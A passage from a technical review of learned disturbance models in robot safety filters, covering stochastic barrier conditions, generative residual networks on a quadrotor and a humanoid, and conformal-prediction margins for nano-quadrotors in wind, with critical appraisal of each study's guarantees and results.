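The learned models on the Segway, AMBER-3M and the small race car each gave the filter a single residual for each measured state. That works poorly when the same measured state can lead to different motions. If a quadrotor carries a weight on a cable and the sensors track only the quadrotor, the weight may pull it left on one flight and right on the next, even at the same height, speed and tilt. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology therefore trained networks to produce a distribution, which gives the possible residuals for a state and how likely each one is. They used such networks in barrier filters on a quadrotor in 2023 and a humanoid in 2025.

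The spread of this distribution does not shrink toward zero as measurements accumulate, unlike the Gaussian-process spread on the Robotarium robots. More flights would improve the description of the swinging weight, but its next pull would be no easier to predict from the quadrotor's state alone.

### Enforcing the barrier condition on average

An ordinary barrier filter is designed to satisfy its condition under every possible disturbance, which is impossible if the disturbance has no upper limit, as with a bell curve. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) explains that, over unlimited time, the chance that a large enough disturbance pushes the robot out of a bounded safe set is 100 percent. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives a simple example in which a system's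 next position is its command plus a random number with a standard deviation of 1, and the system must stay within 1 of the origin. Even with the best command, which is always zero, the system has about a 32 percent chance of leaving at each step and almost certainly leaves within ten steps.

The filter therefore aims for something weaker, a limit on the chance of leaving within K steps. It enforces

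E[h(next)] ≥ α·h(now),

where E is the average over the possible residuals and α, between 0 and 1, is the share of h that must remain after one step. A larger α is stricter, whereas a larger γ in the continuous-time condition was more permissive. For the wall robot, with γ = 2 per second and 100 updates per second, α is 0.98.

A condition on the average still allows bad outcomes. Suppose the wall robot is 20 cm from the wall, so the average next distance must be at least 19.6 cm. A command that leads to 21.6 cm half the time and 17.6 cm the other half satisfies the condition. In the second case, the robot moves 2.4 cm closer to the wall in one step, six times what the ordinary condition allows. If the errors are symmetrical and the filter is at its limit, the robot breaks the ordinary condition about half the time. The method relies on good and bad errors cancelling, so that a run of bad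 errors long enough to use up all of h is rare.

### A network that produces a spread of residuals

For the quadrotor, Cosner, Sadalski and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Modeling of Residuals for Real-Time Risk-Sensitive Safety*, used a conditional variational autoencoder. This is a generative model, which learns to produce random samples that resemble its training data. It assumes that each residual depends on the measured state and on a hidden code, a short list of numbers standing for whatever the sensors missed, such as where the weight was in its swing. Three networks learn together:

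- The encoder takes a state and a recorded residual and estimates which codes could explain the residual.
- The decoder takes a state and a code and returns a mean and covariance for the residual.
- The prior network takes only a state and estimates how likely each code is.

Training adjusts the decoder to give high probability to the recorded residuals. It also penalises differences between the encoder's codes and the prior network's codes, because only the prior network can supply codes in flight, before the residual is known. In flight, the computer draws several codes from the prior network and runs the decoder on each. The overall mean is the average of the decoder's means, and the overall covariance is the average of its covariances plus the covariance of the means.

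Suppose two codes are equally likely. One predicts a push of 0.3 m/s and the other −0.1 m/s, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. The overall mean is 0.1 m/s and the variance is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, which gives a standard deviation of 0.22 m/s. An ordinary network trained to minimise squared error on the same data would predict the mean but not the spread.

The autoencoder was compared with two other models on a simulated point mass, using about three minutes of data. Its average error in the mean was 0.045, compared with 0.059 for a diffusion model. The diffusion model was nearly 100 times slower, too slow for a flying robot's computer. An ordinary network was much faster than either but fitted some of the noise as if it were a real effect.

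### The covariance penalty

The filter needs the average of h over the possible next states, but h at the average next state is much easier to compute. When h is concave (curved like a hill), h at the average state is at least as large as the average of h, by Jensen's inequality. For example, take h = 1 − x², and suppose the next x has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. At the mean, h = 0.75, but the average of h is 1 − 0.5² − 0.2² = 0.71. A filter that used 0.75 would be too optimistic by 0.04.

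Cosner and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a penalty:

h(predicted next state + μ) − (λmax/2)·tr(Σ) ≥ α·h(now).

μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the residual, tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances, and λmax is an upper bound on the curvature of h. In the example, λmax is 2 and tr(Σ) is 0.04, so the penalty is exactly the missing 0.04. For more complicated functions, the penalty may be larger than necessary.

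The penalty depends on the curvature of h, so it can be zero even when the noise is large. The wall robot's h is a distance and has no curvature, so its penalty is zero, and the filter responds the same way to a steady push of 0.1 m/s as to one that varies widely around 0.1 m/s. The penalty is an estimated margin that makes only the average correct, so protection against a run of bad errors has to come from α.

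### The chance of leaving within K steps

The quadrotor study used a limit that the 2023 theory paper had adapted from earlier work on random processes:

P ≤ 1 − α^K·h₀/M,

where P is the chance that h falls below zero within K steps, h₀ is its starting value and M is the highest value it can take. The size of the disturbance does not appear. Once the average condition holds, a gentle breeze and a violent swing have the same limit, which makes it very loose for the breeze.

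Cosner and colleagues derived a limit in 2024 that does depend on the disturbance. It needs two further constants. The one-step error limit δ is the most that h can fall below its predicted average in one step, and σ is a limit on the standard deviation of h after one step. With a = α^K·h₀/δ and v = Kσ²/δ²,

P ≤ e^a · (v/(a + v))^(a + v).

The proof adds up the shortfalls, the amounts by which h is below its average. For h to fall below zero within K steps, the weighted shortfalls must total at least α^K·h₀. Freedman's 1975 inequality bounds the probability of this, given the largest possible single shortfall and the total variance.

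Take K = 10, α = 0.9, h₀ = 1 and δ = 0.1. Then α^K·h₀ is 0.35 and a is 3.49. With σ = 0.05, v is 2.5 and the limit is about 0.18. Doubling σ to 0.1 makes v four times as large and raises the limit to about 0.58. A stricter filter can bring it down again:

| Standard deviation σ | Limit on P with α = 0.9 | Limit on P with α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.04 |

The one-step limit δ matters less here. Doubling it to 0.2, with σ = 0.05 and α = 0.9, raises the limit on P only from 0.18 to 0.24. An engineer can therefore set δ somewhat high. Setting it too low is a more serious mistake, because the theorem then no longer applies.

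Even the newer limit can be far from the true risk. Suppose each step multiplies h by 0.9 and then adds or subtracts 0.1 with equal probability, so σ is 0.1. Even if every step subtracts 0.1, h cannot fall below zero before the seventh step. Counting all 1,024 possible sequences of ten steps gives about a 7 percent chance that h falls below zero, while the limit is 58 percent. A refinement that Cosner and colleagues mention in a footnote lowers the limit to 34 percent. They tested the theory on a simulated walking robot and left hardware tests for later.

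### A falling quadrotor and a swinging load

Cosner and colleagues called their quadrotor filter ORIO (Online Risk-Informed Optimization). Its barrier combined height, vertical speed and tilt to keep the quadrotor off the ground and away from the roof. A person flew the quadrotor for about two minutes to collect training data. During the tests, a motion-capture system measured the quadrotor's position. The onboard computer drew a batch of 200 codes 100 times a second and solved the filter's optimisation 300 times a second.

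They compared ORIO with three other filters. The standard filter used the nominal model alone. The network filter added an ordinary neural network's prediction of the residual but no penalty. The constant filter used the same mean and covariance for every state, computed from all the training data. It came from the 2023 theory paper, where it reduced violations by a simulated four-legged robot on a path one metre wide.

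A simulation came first, with random noise that averaged zero and grew near the ground. Cosner (2025), in *Dynamic Safety Under Uncertainty*, a doctoral thesis, reports how often each filter let h fall below zero in 100 two-second runs:

| Filter | Share of simulated runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| Network | 0.69 |
| Standard | 0.56 |
| Exact mean and covariance | 0.32 |
| ORIO | 0.11 |
| Constant | 0.00 |

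The theoretical limit was 0.82. The network filter did worse than no correction, probably because the noise averaged zero, so there was no mean residual to learn. More surprisingly, ORIO had fewer violations than the filter that knew the exact mean and covariance. The learned model may have overestimated the spread, making ORIO more cautious than an accurate model would have. The constant filter had no violations but was more conservative than ORIO.

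On hardware, the researchers let the quadrotor drop from a hover about 2 m up and relied on the filter to stop it. They ran at least 50 trials with each filter. With the standard filter the quadrotor became unsafe almost immediately, while the other three kept it safe. ORIO and the network filter behaved almost identically. The error came mainly from thrust and from airflow near the ground, which varied little from one drop to the next, so one prediction per state was enough and learning a distribution brought no visible benefit.

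The harder test added a 0.55 kg load on a flexible cable. The filter had the cable's length, which it needed to keep the load off the ground, but not the load's mass or position. The load sometimes swung almost level with the quadrotor. In this test, h fell below zero with the network filter, while Cosner and colleagues report no violations with ORIO. They plot the average of 14 flights, and even 14 flights without a violation would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 19 percent.

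They did not report results for the constant filter with the swinging load. That filter makes some allowance for spread, and it had stayed safe in the drop test and in every simulated run. The comparison therefore shows that ignoring the spread was dangerous. It does not show that the filter needed a spread that changed with the state, which was the reason for training a generative model.

The theorem also explains little of ORIO's clean record. In the load test α was 0.995, which Cosner describes as heuristically chosen. At 300 steps a second, α^K falls to 0.22 after one second and 0.05 after two. Even if the quadrotor started at the highest possible value of h, the theorem would allow a 78 percent chance of a violation in the first second and a 95 percent chance in the first two.

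The guarantee also requires the network to model the disturbance perfectly, as Cosner notes. With a swinging load, even a network that learned the exact distribution for each state would not be enough, because the load's pulls in successive steps are related. A load on a one-metre cable takes about two seconds, or 600 filter steps, to swing back and forth. If it is pulling down now, it will probably pull down for many more steps, and the errors in those steps do not cancel. The theorem requires the average to be right given everything that has happened so far, but ORIO's network takes only the quadrotor's current state as input.

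### A humanoid that learned how it walks

In *SHIELD*, a team that included three of the quadrotor researchers used a Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.32 m tall that weighs about 40 kg. A walking controller moved the robot's joints, and the filter changed only the velocity commands sent to that controller. The nominal model assumed that the robot moved at exactly the commanded forward, sideways and turning velocities. The network estimated the residual, the difference between the robot's actual motion and this model, from the last four positions and commands. The researchers found that including this history greatly improved the model, since a walking robot responds to commands with a delay.

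They tested two walking controllers, Unitree's own and one they had trained by reinforcement learning (automated trial and error in simulation). For each, they recorded about six minutes of walking without obstacles and trained a separate network. On the robot, the software updated the mean and covariance every 1.2 seconds, and the filter adjusted the velocity command 100 times a second.

The learned mean also improved steering. If the robot tends to drift left at 0.05 m/s, the software commands an extra 0.05 m/s to the right. In tests, the robot followed a preset series of velocity commands noticeably better with this correction.

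The user chooses an acceptable risk P for the next K steps, and the software inverts the 2024 formula to find the α that achieves it. In the worked example with σ = 0.1, a risk limit of 4 percent requires α = 0.99, while a limit of 58 percent allows α = 0.9. The software repeats this calculation every K steps, so the filter can be less restrictive when the robot is far from obstacles.

The guarantee weakens quickly over long runs because the researchers add the risks of successive K-step blocks. Their simulation used K = 10 and runs of 2,000 steps, or 200 blocks. With P at 1 percent per block, the total is 200 percent, which gives no guarantee for the run. If the robot followed the published algorithm, which updates the covariance once every K steps, then K was about 120 on hardware. Keeping the total risk below 5 percent for one minute would then require a P of about 0.1 percent per block.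 The paper does not report the value of P used on the robot.

In the simulation, the share of time steps in violation (h below zero) stayed well below the chosen P. This comparison makes the method look better than it should, because P limits the chance that a block of time steps contains any violation. If 1 percent of steps are violations and each falls in a different ten-step block, 10 percent of blocks contain one.

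### The obstacle trials

The hardware trials used a laser scanner to find obstacles, which the software treated as upright cylinders with a radius of 0.3 m. The software gave the robot a safety radius of 0.38 m around its centre of mass, so h reached zero when the centres of the robot and an obstacle were 0.68 m apart. A planner chose a path through the free space, and the filter adjusted the robot's velocity along it.

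Without a filter, the robot did not completely avoid the obstacle because it strayed from the planned path. An ordinary barrier filter, with no learned model, either let the robot hit the obstacle or made it take almost twice as long to reach its goal. *Towards Dynamical Safety on Humanoids with Stochastic Controllers with SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025), a shorter workshop version, associates the overcautious behaviour with α = 0.99. With the learned filter, the robot walked past the obstacle, and the researchers report similar results with several obstacles.

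Neither version gives a number of trials or a collision rate. The researchers counted a run as successful if the robot touched nothing, so a run could succeed even if the robot entered the safety radius, which is a violation. Unlike the ordinary filter, the new one had a learned mean, a covariance penalty and an α that changed during the run. An ordinary filter with a changing α might have done almost as well.

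The team also tested the robot outdoors among pedestrians. A person with a joystick either drove it straight at people or let it stand still until someone came too close. Repeated scans can show where a person is, but the filter's equations predict h as though obstacles stay still during the next step, so the risk calculation does not account for the person's movement. A person walking toward the robot at 1 m/s closes the gap by 1 cm in each step, and the network cannot learn about that motion from six minutes of obstacle-free walking.

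### Where the humanoid's constants came from

The risk calculation is only as good as its constants:

| Constant | Source |
|---|---|
| Acceptable risk P | Chosen by the user |
| Standard deviation σ | Largest value in the recorded data |
| One-step error limit δ | Twice the change in h over one measured stride |
| Robot radius, 0.38 m | Set by the researchers, with no calculation given |

Taking the largest σ in the data is more cautious than taking the average, but it is still an estimate from data recorded while the robot walked without the filter. *SHIELD* also describes σ inconsistently. The text fixes it at the largest recorded value, while the printed algorithm uses the network's current estimate, which could be much smaller.

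Similarly, the equation for the safety condition includes the learned mean, but the printed algorithm uses it only to improve steering and then checks safety as if the robot moved exactly as commanded. Even if the algorithm followed the equation, the network's estimate could be wrong once the filter changed the command, as on AMBER-3M, because the network's input is the command before filtering.

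The one-step limit δ adapts a formula from Cosner and colleagues, who set δ = 2·L·d_max, where d_max is a strict limit on the disturbance and L is the steepest slope of h. The factor of two covers the actual error and the error in the average. The humanoid study replaced L·d_max with the change in h over one stride, measured on the robot. That value depends on where the stride begins, because h flattens out far from obstacles. The simulation used h = 10(1 − e^(−s/2)), where s is the distance to the edge of the safe set in metres. A 30 cm stride that ends at the edge then gives δ = 2.8, while the same stride begun 2 m away gives 1.2.

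The researchers acknowledge that the bounded-error assumption is the more restrictive of the theorem's two assumptions. They argue that it generally holds for their robot because even a fall would produce only a limited difference between the commanded and actual motion. The robot's height of 1.32 m does limit how far it can fall, but this shows only that some limit on the error exists. The researchers took the value of δ from walking, not from falls.

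If a step in the theorem means one run of the filter, which ran every 10 milliseconds, a stride would normally be a large enough limit. A rigid pole as tall as the G1, tipping over from rest, lands with its top moving at about 6 m/s, or 6 cm per filter step. But the notation in the formula for δ suggests that a step means a footstep. In that case the limit could be too small, because a toppling robot can move its upper body farther than one stride.

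Even if δ is large enough, the guarantee can still fail during a fall, because the theorem also requires the filter to keep the expected value of h, given the history so far, high enough at every step. Once the robot is toppling toward an obstacle, there may be no velocity command that does this. The robot moves a few centimetres closer at each step without any single movement exceeding δ, so the bounded-error assumption can hold until the collision.

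A large δ can also make a low limit on P unattainable. Suppose δ = 2.8, from the stride that ended at the edge, with σ = 0.05 and K = 10 as in the worked example. When h is 1, which is about 21 cm from the edge of the safe set, the limit on P is 26 percent even with α = 1. That is the strictest setting, because it does not allow h to fall at all on average. If the user had asked for 5 percent, the equation for α would have no solution.

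The theorem that justifies the covariance penalty covers only a single obstacle. The filter considers only the nearest obstacle at each step and replaces its round edge with a straight line. Between two obstacles, a step away from the nearer one may bring the robot closer to the other, and the nearest obstacle can change from one step to the next. The researchers report that the filter worked with several obstacles in practice, and they leave a proof for that case to future work.

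## Learning in flight: nano-quadrotors in wind

The networks on the quadrotor with the swinging load and on the G1 humanoid had finished training before the tests. Lishuo Pan, Mattia Catellani and colleagues at Brown University and the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia let a network keep learning during flight. They used the Crazyflie 2.1, a 38-gram quadrotor light enough for an ordinary fan to push off course. *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control* (November 2025) used a filter with a learned correction but no margin. The filter in the follow-up paper, *Neural Barriers* (October 2026), computes a margin from the network's recent errors.

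### When the command sets an acceleration

In both studies the quadrotor had to stay at least a distance r₀ from the centre of an obstacle, so h = r² − r₀², where r is its current distance. The filter commands accelerations, so, as with AMBER-3M's feet, the barrier condition has to apply to ψ = dh/dt + γ₁h instead of h. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, gave the general version, the high-order barrier function. Written out, the requirement is

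d²h/dt² + (γ₁ + γ₂)·dh/dt + γ₁γ₂h ≥ 0.

If the command still does not appear, the designer repeats the step. The guarantee covers only starting states where both h and ψ are zero or positive, so it can exclude a quadrotor that is well clear of an obstacle but approaching it too fast. When the condition holds with equality, *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) describes h as behaving like an overdamped second-order system, which settles without oscillating.

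Suppose the wall robot is moving toward the wall at speed v and now commands its acceleration u in that direction. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 2, the condition becomes u ≤ 4h − 4v. At 20 cm from the wall and 0.4 m/s, the robot must brake at 0.8 m/s² or more, which is just enough to keep it within the earlier speed limit of 2h. If an unmodelled push adds an acceleration e toward the wall, the robot settles e/(γ₁γ₂) past the wall. A push of 1 m/s² gives an overrun of 25 cm, or 11 cm if both constants are 3.

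Pan and colleagues compared their filters with an adaptive barrier filter, an older type that also learns during the run. The designer supplies a formula for the residual with a few unknown constants, and the software estimates the constants. The version in *High Order Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions and Exponentially Stabilizing Adaptive Control* (Cohen and Belta, 2022) starts by allowing for every possible value and narrows the range as data arrives. Its guarantee depends on the formula being right. Mirtaba and Cohen (2026), in *High Order Tuners for Adaptive Safety of Robotic Systems*, write that the safety conditions are often conservative and that good performance may require large adaptation gains, which control engineers traditionally avoid. *Safe Adaptive Control With Vanishing Conservativeness for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports tests of a newer adaptive filter on a four-legged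 robot among obstacles.

Pan and colleagues tried two formulas for the flights. One describes a constant push in each direction, and the other describes a push proportional to the quadrotor's position. Neither describes the push from a fan that blows across only part of the flight path.

### The 2025 flights, without a margin

The nominal model treats the quadrotor as a point that accelerates exactly as commanded. To train the network, the software starts from a recorded state, predicts the next one using the nominal model plus the network, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. The correction is a weighted sum of three small networks. Each round of training adds a new network and drops the oldest, so that the filter's model does not change all at once.

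A laptop solved the filter's quadratic program 100 times a second using the latest finished model, while the next model trained on the last ten seconds of flight. Pan and colleagues found that training took 1.33 seconds for networks of the size they flew. The filter therefore always used a slightly old model, an effect they call learning delay.

A tower fan blew an 18 km/h stream of air, about 55 cm wide, across the flight path. The reference path was a circle with a radius of 0.8 m, but the quadrotor had to stay at least 1 m from the circle's centre. The test was demanding because the filter had to keep the quadrotor at least 20 cm outside its reference path, which left it near the 1 m limit throughout. The figures below are averages over ten trials for the two arcs, each an eighth of the circle, where the wind had the most effect.

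| Filter | Time in violation | Average lowest h (m²) | Distance inside the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.1% | −0.34 | 19 cm |
| Adaptive, push proportional to position | 47.2% | −0.23 | 12 cm |
| Adaptive, constant push | 45.4% | −0.22 | 12 cm |
| Network trained in flight | 35.3% | −0.55 | 33 cm |
| Network trained beforehand on 350 s of data | 15.9% | −0.24 | 13 cm |

The last column is calculated from the formula for h. With a limit of 1 m, the distance from the centre is √(1 + h), so h = −0.55 corresponds to 0.67 m, which is 33 cm too close.

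The network that learned in flight did worse than no correction on both measures. Pan and colleagues explain that it needed more data to learn the residual. After the first minute, the quadrotor's path was steadier with this network, on average 4.3 cm from the limit compared with 8.3 cm with the uncorrected filter. However, a quadrotor 4 cm inside the limit counts the same in this average as one 4 cm outside. Without a margin, even a perfect estimate of the average wind would have left the quadrotor on the wrong side of the limit about half the time.

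A simulation with a changing disturbance shows why the time a filter spends in violation should be considered together with the depth of the violation. The pre-trained filter was in violation 68.5 percent of the time, compared with 44.7 percent for the uncorrected filter. But its largest violation averaged about 16 cm, compared with 51 cm for the uncorrected filter.

### Turning recent errors into a margin

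*Neural Barriers* adds a third program between the training, which delivers a new model about twice a second, and the filter, which still runs at 100 Hz. Ten times a second, this program compares the current model's predictions with what the quadrotor has just done and computes a margin. The filter looks for a command that satisfies the barrier condition for every residual within that margin of the network's estimate.

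The margin comes from conformal prediction. With 99 recent errors and a target of 90 percent coverage, the margin is the 90th smallest error. If the next error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, it has a 90 percent chance of being no larger than the margin. This holds for any shape of error distribution, but it requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. That assumption fails when a quadrotor flies in and out of a fan's airflow.

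Pan and colleagues therefore give recent errors more weight, following Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*. That work shows how much of the guarantee remains when conditions drift. For each past error, take the total variation distance between the data as recorded and the data with that error and the next one swapped. The distance is 0 if the swap makes no statistical difference and 1 if it always shows. With weights wᵢ and distances dᵢ, coverage falls short of its target by at most

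Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

For 60 equally weighted errors with a distance of 0.2 each, a 90 percent guarantee drops to about 70 percent. Pan and colleagues state their coverage guarantee without this deduction, which nobody can compute during a flight because the distances depend on how the wind is changing.

The program does use suitable data, since it never tests a network on data that network has already fitted. Whenever a new model arrives, the program empties its store of errors and refills it using measurements taken after that model's training data. This keeps the sample small. The store holds at most 120 errors, about one second of flight, and with two new models a second it would never hold more than about 60. With fewer than nine errors, the formula gives an infinitely wide 90 percent interval.

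### Three fans and two obstacles

For the 2026 flights, Pan and colleagues placed three box fans side by side, producing a wind of 7.6 m/s. The quadrotor tracked a figure-eight reference path around two obstacles 3 m apart and had to stay at least 1 m from the centre of each. According to its formula, the reference path is inside one of these forbidden circles about 84 percent of the time, by up to 20 cm. The edge of the nearer circle was 22 cm from the line of the fans. They tested each filter in five flights of 150 seconds, or about six laps each.

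The researchers tested four versions of the learned filter. Two learned entirely in flight, one beginning training after 500 measurements (4.2 seconds) and the other after 2,400 (20 seconds). The other two used a network trained beforehand, one on a single 150-second flight and the other on that flight and another of the same length. The robust filter in the comparison estimated a worst-case limit on the residual from data but did not learn the residual itself.

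| Filter | Time in violation | Average distance from limit | Average lowest h (m²) | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, no learned residual | 0.06% | 0.27 m | 0.02 | 1 cm outside |
| Learned in flight, 4.2 s warm start | 1.43% | 0.18 m | −0.23 | 12 cm inside |
| Learned in flight, 20 s warm start | 0.38% | 0.16 m | −0.01 | 0.5 cm inside |
| Learned beforehand, one flight | 0.41% | 0.14 m | −0.03 | 1.5 cm inside |
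| Learned beforehand, two flights | 1.38% | 0.12 m | −0.05 | 2.5 cm inside |
| Adaptive, push proportional to position | 53.14% | 0.06 m | −0.11 | 6 cm inside |
| Adaptive, constant push | 53.01% | 0.06 m | −0.14 | 7 cm inside |

The lowest values of h are averages over the five flights, so the robust filter can have a positive lowest value and still spend some time in violation. In the worst flight with each filter, the quadrotor probably came closer than the last column indicates.

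All four learned filters spent much less time in violation than the adaptive ones. Over a 150-second flight, 0.38 percent is about 0.6 seconds and 53 percent is about 80 seconds. However, the filter with the short warm start crossed the limit more deeply than either adaptive filter. A 12 cm intrusion did not necessarily mean a collision, since the limit was a line around the obstacle's centre.

Pan and colleagues write that with the pre-trained filter "safety is preserved throughout the experiment", and that the filters that learned in flight kept their safety guarantee while becoming less cautious. Both claims are inconsistent with their reported averages if safety means that h never falls below zero. The claims accompany a plot of one representative flight per filter, and may be true of those flights. The averages do support the researchers' more modest claim that learning greatly reduced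 violations compared with the adaptive filters.

Learning brought the quadrotor closer to the obstacles than the robust filter did, but with more violations. Excluding the short warm start, as the average distance falls from 0.27 to 0.16, 0.14 and 0.12 m, time in violation rises from 0.06 to 0.38, 0.41 and 1.38 percent. With the pre-trained filter, the second training flight brought the quadrotor closer to the obstacles but did not reduce violations. One possible reason is that a better model has smaller errors, which shrink the margin and leave less room for a sudden gust.

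The researchers did not report a test of the robust filter with its margin reduced until it also flew 0.16 m from the limit. Such a test would have shown whether learning improved this trade-off or only moved to a different point on it. Without wind, the robust filter averaged 0.13 m from the limit and had no violations. The pre-trained filters flew about as close in wind, which suggests that the learned correction removed much of the caution that the wind had made necessary.

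### Two ways to measure the model's error

The program computes the margin from the network's past errors, but no sensor measures the residual directly. Pan and colleagues estimated it in flight by finite differences, dividing the change in the quadrotor's velocity by the time between measurements and subtracting the acceleration that the nominal model predicted. At 120 measurements a second, an error of 1 cm/s in one velocity becomes an error of 1.2 m/s² in the acceleration, more than enough to hide the effect of a gentle wind. They therefore smoothed both the estimated residual and the network's prediction. Smoothing also delays and flattens the effect of a sudden gust in the data, so the recorded errors may be smaller than the real ones when the margin matters most. They acknowledge that the interval is only as valid as this estimate.

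They also derived an interval that avoids finite differences by comparing predicted and measured states. Let q be a limit on the error in the predicted state. Let L and L̂ limit how fast the true and learned residuals change from state to state, and let v and v̂ limit how fast the true and predicted states change over time. Their theorem then bounds the error in the residual by

(L·v + L̂·v̂)/2 + (L̂ + 2)·q.

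The researchers did not use the theorem's interval in flight because it made the filter much more cautious in simulation. With a changing disturbance and one obstacle, the filter that learned during the run stayed an average of 0.36 m from the obstacle with the finite-difference interval and 2.62 m with the theorem's interval. The robust filter without learning stayed closer than that, at 1.59 m.

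The program also does not compute the errors that the theorem assumes. In the proof, the predicted and true paths start together at time zero, and q limits the gap between them at two later times one second apart. The program instead restarts its prediction at every measurement and records the gap after a single step. Suppose a steady wind accelerates the quadrotor by 1 m/s² and the network predicts no wind. Neither residual changes from state to state, so L and L̂ are zero and the bound is 2q. After one step of 0.01 seconds, the predicted velocity is wrong by 0.01 m/s. With q = 0.01, the bound is 0.02 m/s², a fiftieth of the true error. If the prediction ran for a full second, it would be wrong by at least 1 m/s, and the bound would hold.

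Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation with Multi-Step Coverage*, fix the mismatch by dividing by the length of the prediction. Their bound for a window of length T is q/T + L_d·T/2, where L_d limits how fast the residual changes over time. (They use a different formula when q is very small compared with L_d.) For the steady wind, the bound is exactly 1 m/s². In tests on a simulated quadrotor, the method covered the true disturbance 98.8 percent of the time, against a target of 90 percent. But the user must supply L_d, so the bound still depends on an assumption.

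In the simulations for *Neural Barriers*, the theorem's interval covered the true residual 66 to 99 percent of the time, against a target of 60 percent. This coverage does not make the calculation of q correct. Pan and colleagues report that the interval's width came mainly from the first term, which contains the assumed limits on rates of change. They could supply the limit for the true residual because they had written the simulated disturbance.

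### Ninety percent of steps and whole flights

Pan and colleagues tuned the coverage target. They used 60 percent in simulation because higher targets made the filter too cautious at the start, and raised it to 90 percent in flight to prevent collisions. With the finite-difference interval, actual coverage in simulation was 57 to 82 percent. It started low and settled after about ten seconds of data. They report no coverage figure for the flights, where the true residual was unknown.

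Pan and colleagues argue that if the true residual lies within the interval with 90 percent probability, the filter keeps the robot safe with at least that probability. This is reasonable for one step, but misses accumulate over a whole flight, as they did in the wall robot's ten-second run. At 90 percent coverage, the residual would be outside the interval for about 15 seconds of a 150-second flight.

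Most misses do no harm, which is why simulated flights with 60 percent coverage had no violations. The filter assumes the worst residual within the interval, and a real error may push the quadrotor away from the obstacle. Misses are more dangerous when they last longer. Suppose the wall robot is resting at the limit with both rate constants set to 3, and an acceleration of 1 m/s² beyond the margin pushes it toward the wall. The robot goes about 1 cm past the limit if the push lasts 0.1 seconds, and about 9 cm if it lasts one second. Ten 0.1-second misses reduce coverage as much as a single one-second miss, so a harmless flight and a dangerous one can have the same coverage. Flying into a fan's airflow tends to cause long misses, because the model and the recent errors both come from calmer air.

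Other online methods have a similar limitation. *Safety-Critical Control with Offline-Online Neural Network Inference* (2024) widens its interval after a miss and narrows it after a success, which keeps coverage near the target on average but not at any particular moment. Cherenson and Panagou cover a whole planning window at a time instead of a single step, but their guarantee is still an average over an unlimited number of windows.

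A guarantee for a whole flight needs one score per flight, such as the flight's largest model error. Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025) tested this approach in simulation in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*. With one score per flight, the ranking argument applies to flights instead of steps, so 90 percent coverage requires at least nine earlier flights under the same conditions. Each filter made five flights in the 2026 tests, which could support at most 83 percent coverage (five places out of six).

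Even then, the earlier flights need to have used the same filter. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, point out a circular dependence in which the margin changes the commands, the commands change the model's error, and the error determines the margin. In their counterexample, the model predicts the opposite of the command's real effect. Every robot stays safe under the controller that collects the data, but when the filter adds the conformal margin, it pushes harder in the direction it calculates to be safe and drives them all out of the safe set.

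To fix this, they add an allowance for how much the error could grow when the margin changes. If the old margin is 0.5, the latest flights require 0.6, and each unit of change in the margin can change the error by at most 0.2, the new margin must be 0.625. This 0.2 limit again depends on limits on how fast the robot's motion can change, and their formula for it grows exponentially with the length of the run. *Neural Barriers* has no such allowance, but it recalculates the margin ten times a second from flights under the current filter, so it is less exposed to this problem than a method that calibrates once. Even so, each new margin comes after the errors that made it necessary.

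### Other ways to follow a changing wind

AL-Sunni and colleagues, who tested their filter on a small race car, also flew it on a Crazyflie 2.1. The software compared 250,000 candidate sideways forces with the quadrotor's last three steps. As on the car, it used only the best match, so the filter had no margin for error in that estimate. This method can change its estimate within a few steps, whereas a network must first finish a round of training. In the tests, the quadrotor hovered in wind, flew to a goal in wind, and carried a swinging load whose pull kept changing.

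*Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) tested a quadrotor in a narrow passage with a fan blowing into it. Before the flight, the researchers used measurements to fit limits on the wind for different fan speeds. When a simulated flow sensor detected that the quadrotor had reached the wind, the filter recalculated its barrier function to account for the wind. The quadrotor got through in nine of ten attempts with this update, while without it the wind consistently pushed the quadrotor into the obstacle. The researchers suspect that uneven airflow from the fan caused the one failure.

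## How often safety rested on tuned, estimated or verified margins

The quadrotor in the windy passage used wind limits fitted to measurements but still failed once in ten attempts. The table below sorts the hardware tests by the margin each robot used, which was often not the one in the paper's theorem. If a study compared several filters, the entry describes the learned one. A dash marks a detail that is unclear in the published account. For a margin that varies with the robot's state, "yes" in the fifth column means the rule for computing it was fixed before the run.

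| Robot | Study | What was learned | Margin on the robot | Fixed before the run? | Runs | Violations reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segway, pitch rate | Taylor and colleagues, 2019 | Residual in dh/dt | None | No margin | 1 plotted | None in that run |
| Segway, pitch angle and rate | Taylor and colleagues, 2020 | Residual in dh/dt | None | No margin | 1 | h stayed above a calculated floor |
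| AMBER-3M biped | Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues | Residual in the barrier condition | None in the filter, but wider stones | Yes (stones) | – | Up to 1.9 cm |
| Race car | AL-Sunni and colleagues | Tyre stiffness and grip | None | No margin | 2 (11 laps) | – |
| Nano-quadrotor | AL-Sunni and colleagues | Sideways force | None | No margin | – | – |
| Nano-quadrotor | Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Residual in the motion | None | No margin | 10 per version | 16 to 35% of the time in the windiest arcs |
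| A1 quadruped | Cosner and colleagues | Margin settings | Tuned | Yes, but changed between runs | 30 | Plotted, not counted |
| Class-8 truck | Alan and colleagues | Size of the braking error | Tuned | Yes | 27 | With 4 of 9 settings |
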